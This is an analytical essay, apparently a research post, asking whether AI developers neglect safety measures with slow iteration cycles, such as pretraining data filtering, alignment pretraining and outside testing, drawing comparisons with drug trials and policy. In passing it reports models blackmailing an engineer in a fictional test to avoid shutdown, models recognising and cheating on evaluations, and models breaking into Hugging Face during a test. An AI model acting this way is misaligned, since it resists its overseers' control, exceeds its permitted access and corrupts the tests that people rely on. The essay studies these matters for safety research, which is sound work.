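With both the filters and OpenAI's monitoring, the developer acted when it could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability, and accepted a substantial running cost. But such warnings tend to come when a model is nearly finished and only quick measures can still protect it. Urgency can therefore favour measures with short iteration cycles, even at a developer willing to spend heavily on safety.

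As the hypothesis predicts, none of these measures requires a developer to pretrain a new model. The pattern would be stronger evidence if developers had also passed over slow measures that promised as much safety.

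## Which safety measures have been delayed, cut back or dropped?

A developer may pass over a slow measure because it didn't work, because the risk came to seem smaller, or because something better appeared, rather than because of its iteration cost. We can separate these explanations by comparing a measure's experimental results with the reasons developers gave for their decisions. We start with pretraining measures because developers should neglect these most if the hypothesis is right.

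### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues ran one of the most thorough public tests of filtering. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of those common in papers on dangerous biology, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In the strictest version, the team deleted every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier checked flagged documents in the last stage of training and let the harmless ones back in. The filtered models kept their general knowledge, and on one form of the biology test they did no better than chance.

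Filtering had its largest advantage when the team fine-tuned the models on the missing biology. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, and earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps of such training. Filtering held up for 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of biology text. It also held up when the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could look up what had been filtered out of its training data.

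Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained new models on the rest. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Filtering therefore removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance on harmless tests did not fall significantly.

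The Anthropic team also learned, and could learn only by pretraining a model, that the filter that does best on a quick test can be the wrong choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written rules was their best classifier at recognising artificial examples of harmful text. But when they added it as a second check on the real data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained without any filtering.

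Filtering may work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words and word fragments about medicine from training data, instead of whole documents. A model with 1.8 billion parameters would then need about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach a given level of medical ability as it would without filtering, and the slowdown grew with model size. If filtering out dangerous biology has a similar effect, a developer who tests it on small models could underrate it.

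### What developers say about filtering

Several developers do filter their pretraining data, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" at Google. OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-4o and reused the filters for gpt-oss, two models it released for download in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms the filtering, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company also roughly halved its use of several biology datasets.

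Adding a filter to a training run that will happen anyway costs little. Finding out how well the filter works costs far more, because a developer has to pretrain one model with it and one without. Developers publish little about this testing. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had judged the result. "Who knows if they do it," a researcher said of private AI companies in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Iteration cost may therefore affect how good the filters are more than whether developers use them, but developers have published too few details for us to check.

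According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), most of OpenAI's effective testing and safety work came after pretraining because filtering pretraining data alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. For example, a question about a drug overdose may come from a worried parent or from someone planning to hurt a relative, and removing the underlying medical facts would keep the model from helping the parent.

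In a fuller explanation on X, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, said the company had found that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect. Removing enough to make a real difference would probably have made the model much less useful for science, he said, and models can increasingly do their own research anyway. He also preferred Anthropic's filters on requests and answers because they adapt to more kinds of threat and are easy to update against new attacks.

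Most of Wei's reasons concern how well filtering works, and the small effect that Chen and colleagues measured supports him. He also cited ease of updating, which is an iteration-cost reason, so his account gives some support to both explanations. Wei gave no figures and said that more research might have produced better results. O'Brien and colleagues got much stronger results with a simple filter, but they used a small model and tested knowledge rather than long tasks with tools. For a model that people can download, filters on requests and answers are no substitute, because users can leave them out.

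A developer might want one model that knows advanced virology, for approved laboratories, and another that doesn't, for everyone else. If it removed that knowledge by filtering the training data, it would have to pretrain both models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost of doing this for a leading model prohibitive.

The post describes a possible way around this, developed with the research company AE Studio. The developer adds a removable module to the model for each sensitive subject, and only that module learns from text on the subject. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

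### Teaching good behaviour before post-training

Pretraining data can also affect how a model behaves. The internet contains many stories in which AI turns against people, and a model trained on them may learn to behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wrote millions of documents in which an AI faces a temptation, such as a chance to avoid being shut down, and behaves well. These made up about 1 percent of the training text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one good and one bad option. Deleting most discussion of AI from the training data reduced bad choices from 45 to 31 percent, while adding the good examples reduced them to 9 percent.

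*Safety Mid-Training* had models write out their reasoning about harmful and ordinary requests, then trained them on that reasoning before post-training. The table gives its results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Source | Outcome | Without the measure | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Bad choices before post-training | 45% | 9% |
| Tice and colleagues | Bad choices after post-training | 34% | 9% |
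| *Safety Mid-Training* | Successful attacks before fine-tuning | 34.1% | 6.6% |
| *Safety Mid-Training* | Successful attacks after fine-tuning with safety examples | 10.8% | 5.5% |
| *Safety Mid-Training* | Successful attacks after fine-tuning without safety examples | 13.6% | 7.6% |

The stage of training made a difference in itself. Attacks succeeded 7.5 percent of the time when the mid-training team used the reasoning data for mid-training, but 22.8 percent of the time when they used the same data for fine-tuning, which was no better than standard fine-tuning.

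But a developer may not need to start at the beginning of pretraining. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on the good examples only at the end, in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens after 550 billion tokens of ordinary training. After post-training, this model made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had seen such examples throughout. A full run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. At the same rate per token, the extra stage would cost roughly $70. It also lowered the model's average benchmark score by 2 points rather than 4.

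Minder and colleagues, who added an imagined assistant's comments to pretraining documents, had less encouraging results from a late start. Adding the comments only in mid-training was enough to make their models resist attempts to talk them into harmful answers. But it didn't change which values the models prioritized, and in moral dilemmas the larger model made fewer risky choices only if the comments had been included from the start. The two studies' results may differ because Tice and colleagues used test scenarios close to the documents in the training data, whereas these dilemmas involved situations the comments hadn't targeted.

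Even the early version helped in the dilemmas only when the post-training examples matched the assistant in the comments. A developer that adopted it would therefore also have to redesign part of its post-training, which would make each round larger.

### Does mid-training make adoption more likely?

OpenAI's researchers tried the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) says they studied mid-training because it is "easier to derisk" than a change to pretraining, and so "more likely to be adopted". Here a developer comes close to stating the hypothesis, although the risk of spoiling an expensive training run is a slightly different concern from the cost of an iteration.

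Documents about well-behaved AI helped on scenarios like those they described, but made little difference in realistic conversations or in tasks where the model used tools. On several tests, documents about badly behaved AI improved behaviour just as much, possibly because either kind makes the subject more prominent to the model. If OpenAI doesn't adopt this version, these weak results would be enough to explain why.

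Anthropic did adopt a related measure. In 2025 its researchers found that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on similar scenarios in which it behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the model also explained its values reduced it to about 3 percent. The team got the same improvement with far less data by training the model to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical problems.

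They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI. Training on a large, well-constructed set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used the post's methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

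This training comes before reinforcement learning, so it counts against the idea that developers only change the final stages. But it doesn't require a new pretraining run, because the team could start from an existing model and try many sets of documents. The first set of stories contained only 14 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues say they mostly experimented with fine-tuning because it was easier to iterate with, and that trying many versions of a dataset was among the most important parts of the work. The LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* points out that the distinction between mid-training and post-training is loose here and depends partly on the amount of data.

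A short cycle therefore seems to have helped Anthropic develop and adopt the measure, but the blackmail results also gave the company a reason to act, and the measure worked. The case from Minder and colleagues, in which some benefits appear only with an early start, would fit the hypothesis best. None of the developers here reports adding such material from the beginning of pretraining. But the evidence for doing so dates only from August 2026 and comes from models of up to 3 billion parameters, so it is too early to call this neglect.

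### Outside testing before release

Developers also ask independent organisations to test models before release, and these tests have become shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks.

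The testers told Axios about several other limits. Larger tests use more computing power than some groups can afford. Testers often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage cap. Suppose a tester is looking for a failure that occurs once in 5,000 attempts, and the cap allows 500 attempts a day. The tester has about an 86 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once in 20 days, and a 39 percent chance in five days.

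Good test material can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000. When he raised the problem, a leading AI company replied that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

Developers probably didn't cut testing because the risk looked smaller, since the Axios article appeared a week after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A more plausible reason is that outside tests have become less useful. Models increasingly recognise and cheat on them, and many score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the results no longer distinguish one model from another. But those problems are a reason to design better tests, which would need more time.

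Developers have a reason to keep testing short, because each extra week can delay a release. Computing cost is a weaker explanation for the usage caps, since raising them would cost a large developer very little compared with training the model. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, attributes the short windows and limited access to companies' power over testers. Companies give access voluntarily, he told Axios, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Both explanations can be true, because developers' preference for speed would matter less if testers could insist on more time.

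Much of this evidence comes from testers, who want more access, and no one has published a consistent record of how much time they get. Some testers also want testing to happen earlier. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organisation, argues that a check just before release may come too late because a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests. If developers moved outside testing earlier, a shorter final window would matter less.

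### Interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. For several years, much of their work relied on sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that people can understand each feature. For example, one feature might respond to legal language and another to attempts at deception.

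In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes on the model's raw activations did better than probes that used the autoencoder's features, particularly on kinds of request that the probes hadn't been trained on. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, saying that the method hadn't worked well enough and that a cheaper one was already available.

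Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later described a broader change in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He wants the work to use "empirically testable proxy tasks" that bear on important safety problems in today's models. This is partly a preference for quick feedback, since a researcher can find out in days whether a tool helps detect harmful requests but may need years to learn whether a theory of the whole model is right. The change came after the disappointing results, so we can't treat that preference as its original cause.

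Anthropic's goals for interpretability had been more ambitious. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team would now concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was going well.

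Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced one such method in May. It turns activations into ordinary text, whereas sparse autoencoders produce complex output that people still have to interpret. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its products, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Two of the rival explanations therefore apply to Anthropic's decision, since the old goal proved hard to reach and a more promising method appeared. The 18-month limit, by contrast, resembles the drug companies' preference for short lags, because it rules out slower projects even if they would eventually be worth more. But this doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is less patient than the public. If much more dangerous models could arrive within a few years, the public would also want safety research to produce results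 before then. The limit applies to the total time until a project is useful, whether that takes many short rounds or one long one.

### A risk category that OpenAI removed

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, meaning the ability to change what people believe or do, from the dangerous abilities covered by its Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out which abilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, including covert influence campaigns.

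Persuasion is expensive to test well, because testers have to find out whether real people change their minds and whether the change lasts. In 2024, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o moved people's political opinions and rated its persuasiveness in text as a medium risk, only just above low. OpenAI's new approach relies on measures it can change after release, which fits a preference for short rounds of revision.

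But OpenAI didn't give the cost of testing as its reason for treating persuasion differently from biological weapons. The updated framework concentrates on severe harms that are immediate or irreversible, and the company can often stop an influence campaign by closing the accounts behind it. That argument is reasonable, at least for organised misuse, but it is weaker where a model gradually changes the views of ordinary users, since no account would stand out for investigators to close.

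## How far does the comparison with drug companies hold?

Drug companies and AI developers both pay for projects that may well fail, and the most convincing tests of those projects are expensive and come late. Both have rivals who may finish first, and neither earns everything its work is worth to others. Many research industries share these features, so they make the hypothesis plausible but provide little evidence about AI in particular. The differences are more informative because they change the effects we should expect a slow test to have.

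### A slow test stops a drug but not a model

A drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted its trial results. If the trials would take too long, the company drops the drug and loses all the sales it would have made. An AI developer that finds a safety test too slow can usually skip it and release the model anyway, and may lose no sales by doing so. Iteration cost could therefore have a stronger effect in AI.

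Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. Governments can also step in after a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety, notes that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. The department cited national security and export controls, and the order didn't result from a trial that every model has to pass.

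Developers can also change a model after release, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update. This makes a quick, imperfect test easier to defend than it would be in medicine, as long as the harm shows up soon and can be undone. The argument doesn't apply to models that people have downloaded, because the developer can't recall the copies.

A drug is a whole product that earns its own revenue if it succeeds, whereas a safety measure is usually one feature of a model. A cleaned dataset, for example, earns money only through the model, and customers may never know it was used. We therefore can't compare the profits from two safety measures the way Budish and colleagues compare the profits from two drugs. Developers can also combine measures, so leaving one out does less harm if another covers the same risk.

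### Rivals set the clock

Patents have little influence on the pace of AI development, but a rival's next release can pressure AI developers much as patent expiry pressures drug companies. Suppose a new model will lead the market for 26 weeks, until a competitor overtakes it on a fixed date. Delaying the model by one week to finish a safety measure uses up 4 percent of that lead, and a ten-week delay uses up 38 percent. The public would also wait ten weeks for the model, but it has much less reason to care which company is ahead. Unlike with a patent, though, only work that delays the release shortens the lead.

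AI developers are under a lot of pressure to move quickly. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, which they will have to justify with steadily better models. They also have to keep customers from switching to open models that can be cheaper to run.

Changes in the companies' promises are more direct evidence that rivals matter. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. Its 2026 policy commits it to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic argues that the risk depends on what several developers do, and that acting alone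 could be counterproductive. If that is right, even a developer that wanted exactly what the public wants might hurry. But rivals don't always determine whether a developer pauses. OpenAI put its largest reinforcement learning run on hold in August without waiting for other companies to do the same.

### AI labour may widen the gap

Iteration costs in AI can also change much faster than the length of a cancer trial can. Delaney, Guest and Williams wrote in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that attempts to automate scientific research had so far achieved limited success. Since then, Claude has found working fixes for ten alignment failures.

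AI labour speeds up some parts of a round more than others. Suppose a post-training round takes 7 days, 4 of staff work and 3 of computing, and a round that begins with pretraining takes 70 days, 14 of staff work and 56 of computing. If AI does the staff work ten times as fast, the rounds shrink to 3.4 and 57.4 days. The pretraining round then takes about 17 times as long as the post-training round, up from 10 times. A study with human participants might hardly get shorter. Safety measures with short rounds would therefore gain the most, unless developers use AI labour to make small experiments better at predicting the results of large ones.

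### Value that the developer doesn't capture

Developers could also neglect safety for reasons unrelated to the length of a round. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency suffers rather than the provider. The provider still has some reason to make the model safer, because the agencies will pay more for a safer one.

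In the model, the provider first decides how many safety training examples to buy, *n*. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm can add *k* examples of its own, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + (*n* + 1)^ρ)^β.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training. The exponent β reflects how quickly accidents fall as training data grows. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general examples carry over to the firm's particular task.

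The provider pays for all of its examples but receives only part of what they save the firms. Let φ be its bargaining power, again between 0 and 1. If the firms pay a subscription and still add some examples of their own, the provider's investment as a fraction of the level that would maximise the industry's total profit is

φ^(1/(1 − ρ)).

When φ and ρ are both 0.5, the provider buys about a quarter of the ideal number of examples. The firms would gain collectively by paying the provider to buy more, but they can't arrange this because they bargain separately.

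Underinvestment in safety isn't certain in Tsoy's economic model. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits, and in some cases this also raises what the provider can charge for a safer AI model. For the main results, Tsoy assumes a single provider that isn't liable for accidents, identical firms, and an AI model that doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business. Tsoy covers only minor errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The provider would probably capture even less of the value of preventing a catastrophe, because most of the people it protected wouldn't be paying for the AI model, directly or indirectly.

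This model leaves out time and assumes that money spent on safety always works. The provider could therefore underinvest even if it could test every measure in an afternoon, so a low level of safety work is not in itself evidence for the iteration-cost hypothesis. The model does predict a strong response to price. When ρ is 0.5 and the firms still add examples of their own, halving the provider's cost per example makes it buy four times as many. To separate the two explanations, we would need a case in which rounds became shorter but not cheaper.

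### Choosing what satisfies other people

Redwood Research offers another explanation. Its model, in which developers get the most safety they can for a given loss of usefulness, fails when the pressure for safety comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A company whose employees complain without having thought much about the risks will adopt whatever calms them with the least burden to the company. Outside assessors have to use arguments that their audience will accept, and the company will concentrate on those. Legislators have to choose measures in advance that officials can verify, and companies may lobby to change them. In each case, how much a measure improves safety has much less influence on whether the company adopts it. Redwood Research thinks such cases may matter more than those in which developers trade safety against usefulness efficiently.

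The effect of outside pressure is hard to distinguish from a preference for short rounds, because measures that are easy to show to outsiders are often quick to revise too. Anyone can watch a filter block a dangerous request, for example, but few people can inspect a cleaned dataset. Measures that are quick to revise but invisible to the public, such as inoculation prompting, help separate the two explanations. Anthropic adopted that technique although the public never sees the training prompts it changes, so outside pressure doesn't explain its adoption well.

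Other measures are slow but visible. The Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on whether they run trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. If companies ran more of these trials because of the grades, even though the trials were still slow, that would be evidence that outside pressure influences which measures companies adopt.

### Are the neglected areas the slow ones?

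If developers avoid slow work, their published safety research should have gaps where results take longest. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Research on making better use of human feedback accounted for 39 percent of the papers, and interpretability for 24 percent. The team expected three areas with few or no papers to remain unattractive to companies: safety by design, the risks of interactions between AI systems, and "model organisms", which are simple models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

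Of these, only safety by design is clearly slow. It includes attempts to replace today's methods with systems whose behaviour can be proved safe. Model organisms are easier to study than leading models, and Delaney and colleagues attribute their neglect to companies' worries about reputation, regulation and liability. Interpretability was popular even though its larger goals were years away. It may have been more popular than the figures suggest, since Arthur Conmy estimated in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024) that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's papers on the subject. The forecast for model organisms also now looks wrong, because the models that researchers trained to sabotage Anthropic's work are model organisms.

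In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI from five AI companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in real use, and credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. The table divides some of their counts by each group's total output (3,578 papers for the universities and 1,527 for the companies).

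| Topic | University papers | Share of university output | Company papers | Share of company output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Medical use | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |

Companies gave relatively more attention than universities to accuracy, which customers want, and less to misinformation and medical use. The two groups gave about the same share of attention to behaviour, which includes some of the slowest effects to measure, such as lasting changes in what people believe. These similar shares don't suggest that companies avoid slow topics more than universities do, although six papers are too few to settle the question. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on addiction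 to AI or on people forming relationships with it. They also point out that companies hold the records of how people use their products and have legal and commercial reasons not to publish bad news.

More recently, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found a similar gap. For their paper *Brainrot*, they searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to mental health or thinking skills. None covered deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising when they rely on AI. Deskilling may take months and many conversations to appear, whereas a toxic sentence is recognisable at once. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers prefer threats that are easy to identify and topics that promise quick progress. Of these counts, theirs best supports the idea that the neglected areas are those where progress is slow. But they describe their explanations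 as largely their own perception, and they note that companies have no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use AI less.

Researchers outside companies also prefer quick measurement. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 94 percent of the 2,182 safety papers relied on automated metrics. University researchers, who don't have products to release, wrote many papers at these conferences, so release dates can't be the whole explanation.

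Iteration cost also can't easily explain some differences between AI companies. The Future of Life Institute counted papers relevant to extreme risks from 2023 to May 2026 and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, but none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. These companies could all choose from much the same quick and slow measures, so their leaders' priorities, their money or their willingness to publish probably matter more to whether they publish safety research at all.

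The trend in safety research depends on whether one counts papers or measures safety's share of all research. Anthropic's safety papers rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, according to *AI Safety Index* data. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) found that safety fell as a share of the research posts on the company's website over the same years. Both can be true if Anthropic's other output grew faster.

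### What a decisive test would need

Budish and colleagues used blood cancers to separate trial length from how long patients live. The closest equivalent in AI would be a safety measure whose rounds became shorter while nothing else about it changed. This could happen, for instance, if researchers proved that a small-model test reliably predicted how a change to pretraining data would work in a large model.

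We could then compare the change in the measure's adoption with the change for a similar measure whose cycle time stayed the same. Suppose the share of new model releases using the first measure rose from 25 to 50 percent, and the share using the second rose from 30 to 40 percent. The estimated effect would be 25 minus 10, or 15 percentage points. We could check the method on a measure whose rounds were shortened from a day to an hour. That should have little effect, just as surrogate endpoints made little difference for cancers that kill quickly.

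Ideally, the improvement would come from outside the companies, because developers work hardest to speed up the measures they already want. Anthropic made its filters much cheaper to run after adopting them, so a comparison of cost and adoption could easily reverse cause and effect. There are also few leading developers, and several releases from one company aren't independent decisions.

The cancer study's comparison of private and public funding would need a list of safety problems that doesn't depend on what people have chosen to study. An existing list of AI risks could serve as a start. Experts who hadn't seen the research counts would estimate *t*, the number of months the shortest convincing test of a solution to each problem would take. Researchers would then count the projects on each problem by type of funder and fit

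log(expected number of projects) = α + β*t* + δ*C* + γ(*t* × *C*),

where *C* is 1 for company projects and 0 for publicly funded ones. The coefficient β measures how much public funders avoid slow problems, and γ measures how much more companies avoid them. If β were −0.05 and γ were −0.03, each additional month would go with about 5 percent fewer public projects and 8 percent fewer company ones. The comparison would also have to allow for how much of the benefit companies could capture and how visible the work was to outsiders, or it would confuse iteration cost with the explanations from Tsoy and Redwood Research.

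At least one case in AI safety already resembles the publicly funded 18-year prostate cancer trial. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers on safety by design, while a British government agency was putting £59 million into AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. The agency may have chosen the subject partly because companies were neglecting it, as with the cancer trial.

Universities would be a weaker benchmark than the National Cancer Institute, which had the money to run trials for decades. Anthropic and OpenAI typically offer outside researchers up to $1,000 in credits for using their models, which is too little to train a new one. Academics may choose quick projects because they have no other option. Company money also reaches many outside researchers. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties in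 about half of the published work. The ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and sparse in research on how the platforms work. A company may avoid research on how its platform works because the findings could embarrass it, even if the research would be quick.

Papers and releases also leave out the projects that managers turned down. A developer's internal records of proposed safety projects, with the expected cost, time and benefit of each, would show whether managers rejected slow proposals more often than quick ones of similar value.

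## Which policies would change what developers choose?

Governments can influence which projects companies take on without seeing the ones managers turned down. Budish and colleagues modelled three policies that could lead drug companies to take on longer projects: accepting surrogate endpoints, subsidising research with long lags, and starting the patent clock when a drug goes on sale. Governments can also require slow tests, make companies pay for harm, or reserve computing power for safety. All of these policies have counterparts in AI, though several are still proposals.

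### Making slow tests shorter

Surrogate endpoints have the best evidence, because blood cancer research shows how companies respond when trials get shorter. The AI counterpart would be a quick test that has been compared with slow tests on enough different safety measures to know how well it predicts the slow tests' results.

A public laboratory could test whether small models predict how pretraining measures work in larger ones. It could try ten measures on small models, then pretrain eleven models the size of Olmo 3, one with each measure and one without any. At $1.95 million per run, the eleven large runs would cost about $21 million. If developers learned from the results how to make small tests more reliable, the developer in the earlier example, with 12 weeks before a release, could be as likely to have a pretraining measure ready in time as a post-training one. But leading models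 are far larger than Olmo 3, so companies would also have to contribute results from their own training runs.

Shared models can save time too. The Olmo 3 team published copies of its model saved at different stages of training. A safety team that starts from the copy saved after pretraining can repeat mid-training and one fine-tuning run in about 46,000 chip-hours, less than 5 percent of what training from scratch would take. But a team studying data filtering would need pairs of models pretrained with and without the filter, which are much rarer.

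Many proposed rules assume that good tests already exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because its evaluations, audits and government purchasing conditions all rely on methods that nobody has developed yet. This is a reason to fund the validation of tests early, since a rule that requires an unreliable test could make developers optimise for the wrong thing.

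### Paying for part of the work

In the United States, the best-known subsidy for neglected drugs is the orphan drug tax credit. Since 1983, it has let companies claim back part of the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases, originally 50 percent and now 25 percent. The economist Wesley Yin found in 2008 that the law produced a lasting increase in new trials for the more common of these diseases, but a much more limited response for the rarest. A subsidy seems to work best when the company can also expect reasonable sales.

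The orphan drug credit depends on how rare a disease is, whereas Budish and colleagues analyse a subsidy for projects with long lags. Their model shows why a flat rate wouldn't correct the bias. Suppose a drug's yearly profit under patent equals its yearly benefit to the public, and the company has a 20-year patent and is no more impatient than the public. For the company to invest whenever the public would want it to, the subsidy must cover 42 percent of the cost at a 3-year lag and 90 percent at an 18-year lag, because the company earns nothing during part of the drug's useful life. A flat 50 percent subsidy would be more than the short project needs and far too little for the long one.

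In AI, public money mostly goes to researchers outside the leading companies. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, in grants of up to £1 million (about $1.3 million). The largest grant wouldn't pay for one pretraining run of Olmo 3, but would pay for more than 30 runs of the size Tice and colleagues used to test their stories about well-behaved AI.

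Government-funded computers can support larger experiments. Isambard-AI, one such machine in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips. If these were as fast as the chips used for Olmo 3, the whole machine could repeat that model's pretraining in about a week and a half, allowing for some lost time. A safety team would rarely get the whole machine, though, so a large experiment could still take months.

Outside researchers can't make companies adopt their findings, but companies do try some of them, as OpenAI's researchers did with the documents from Tice and colleagues. A grant could also require the team to test its measure at the stage of training where a developer would use it, which would leave less work for the developer.

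### Raising the reward for long projects

If patents started when a drug went on sale, long trials would no longer use up patent time. With this change and a discount factor of 0.95, the model of Budish and colleagues gives the following shares for the company.

| Extra impatience | Patent starts | Share at a 3-year lag | Share at an 18-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*h* = 1) | At invention | 58% | 10% |
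| None (*h* = 1) | At sale | 64% | 64% |
| Some (*h* = 0.95) | At invention | 36% | 4% |
| Some (*h* = 0.95) | At sale | 38% | 18% |

The change removes the bias completely if the company is as patient as the public. If the company is less patient, the change helps but leaves a large gap between the short project and the long one. The public would also pay high prices for longer. Budish and colleagues consider their analysis of patent reform only suggestive, because they couldn't measure how much of the bias comes from patents.

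The US has also tried rewarding drug companies with faster reviews. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against certain tropical diseases has received a priority review voucher, and Congress later added rare childhood diseases. The voucher entitles its holder to an FDA review of another drug with a target of six months instead of ten. Companies can sell their vouchers, and prices have ranged from about $67 million to $350 million.

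Vouchers have a mixed record. Novartis earned the first voucher for tropical diseases with Coartem, a malaria drug it had already sold in other countries for years. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the few existing studies had found little or no effect on drug development. The companies it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but usually as one factor among several. A voucher's market value also doesn't depend on how long the drug that earned it spent in trials.

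An AI developer has less use for a voucher, because US law doesn't make every new model wait for approval, though that could change. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft that would let the federal government block releases. If the government began reviewing models before release, it could offer a faster review to developers that had already completed slow tests.

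Government purchasing is a more immediate option. An agency could buy only models that had passed a long study with people, or pay more for models trained on filtered data. The developer would earn something from a measure that ordinary customers never notice. But the reward would be small for a company with little government business, and the Institute for Security and Technology's objection about missing methods applies here too. Agencies could start with conditions that are easier to check, such as requiring the developer to run a particular study and publish the results.

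### Requiring the slow work

The FDA's power over drugs comes from a rule, in US law since 1962, that a company can't sell a new drug without evidence that it works. Such rules also discourage some drug development. For example, fewer diabetes drugs entered phase 2 trials after the agency asked for more evidence on heart safety.

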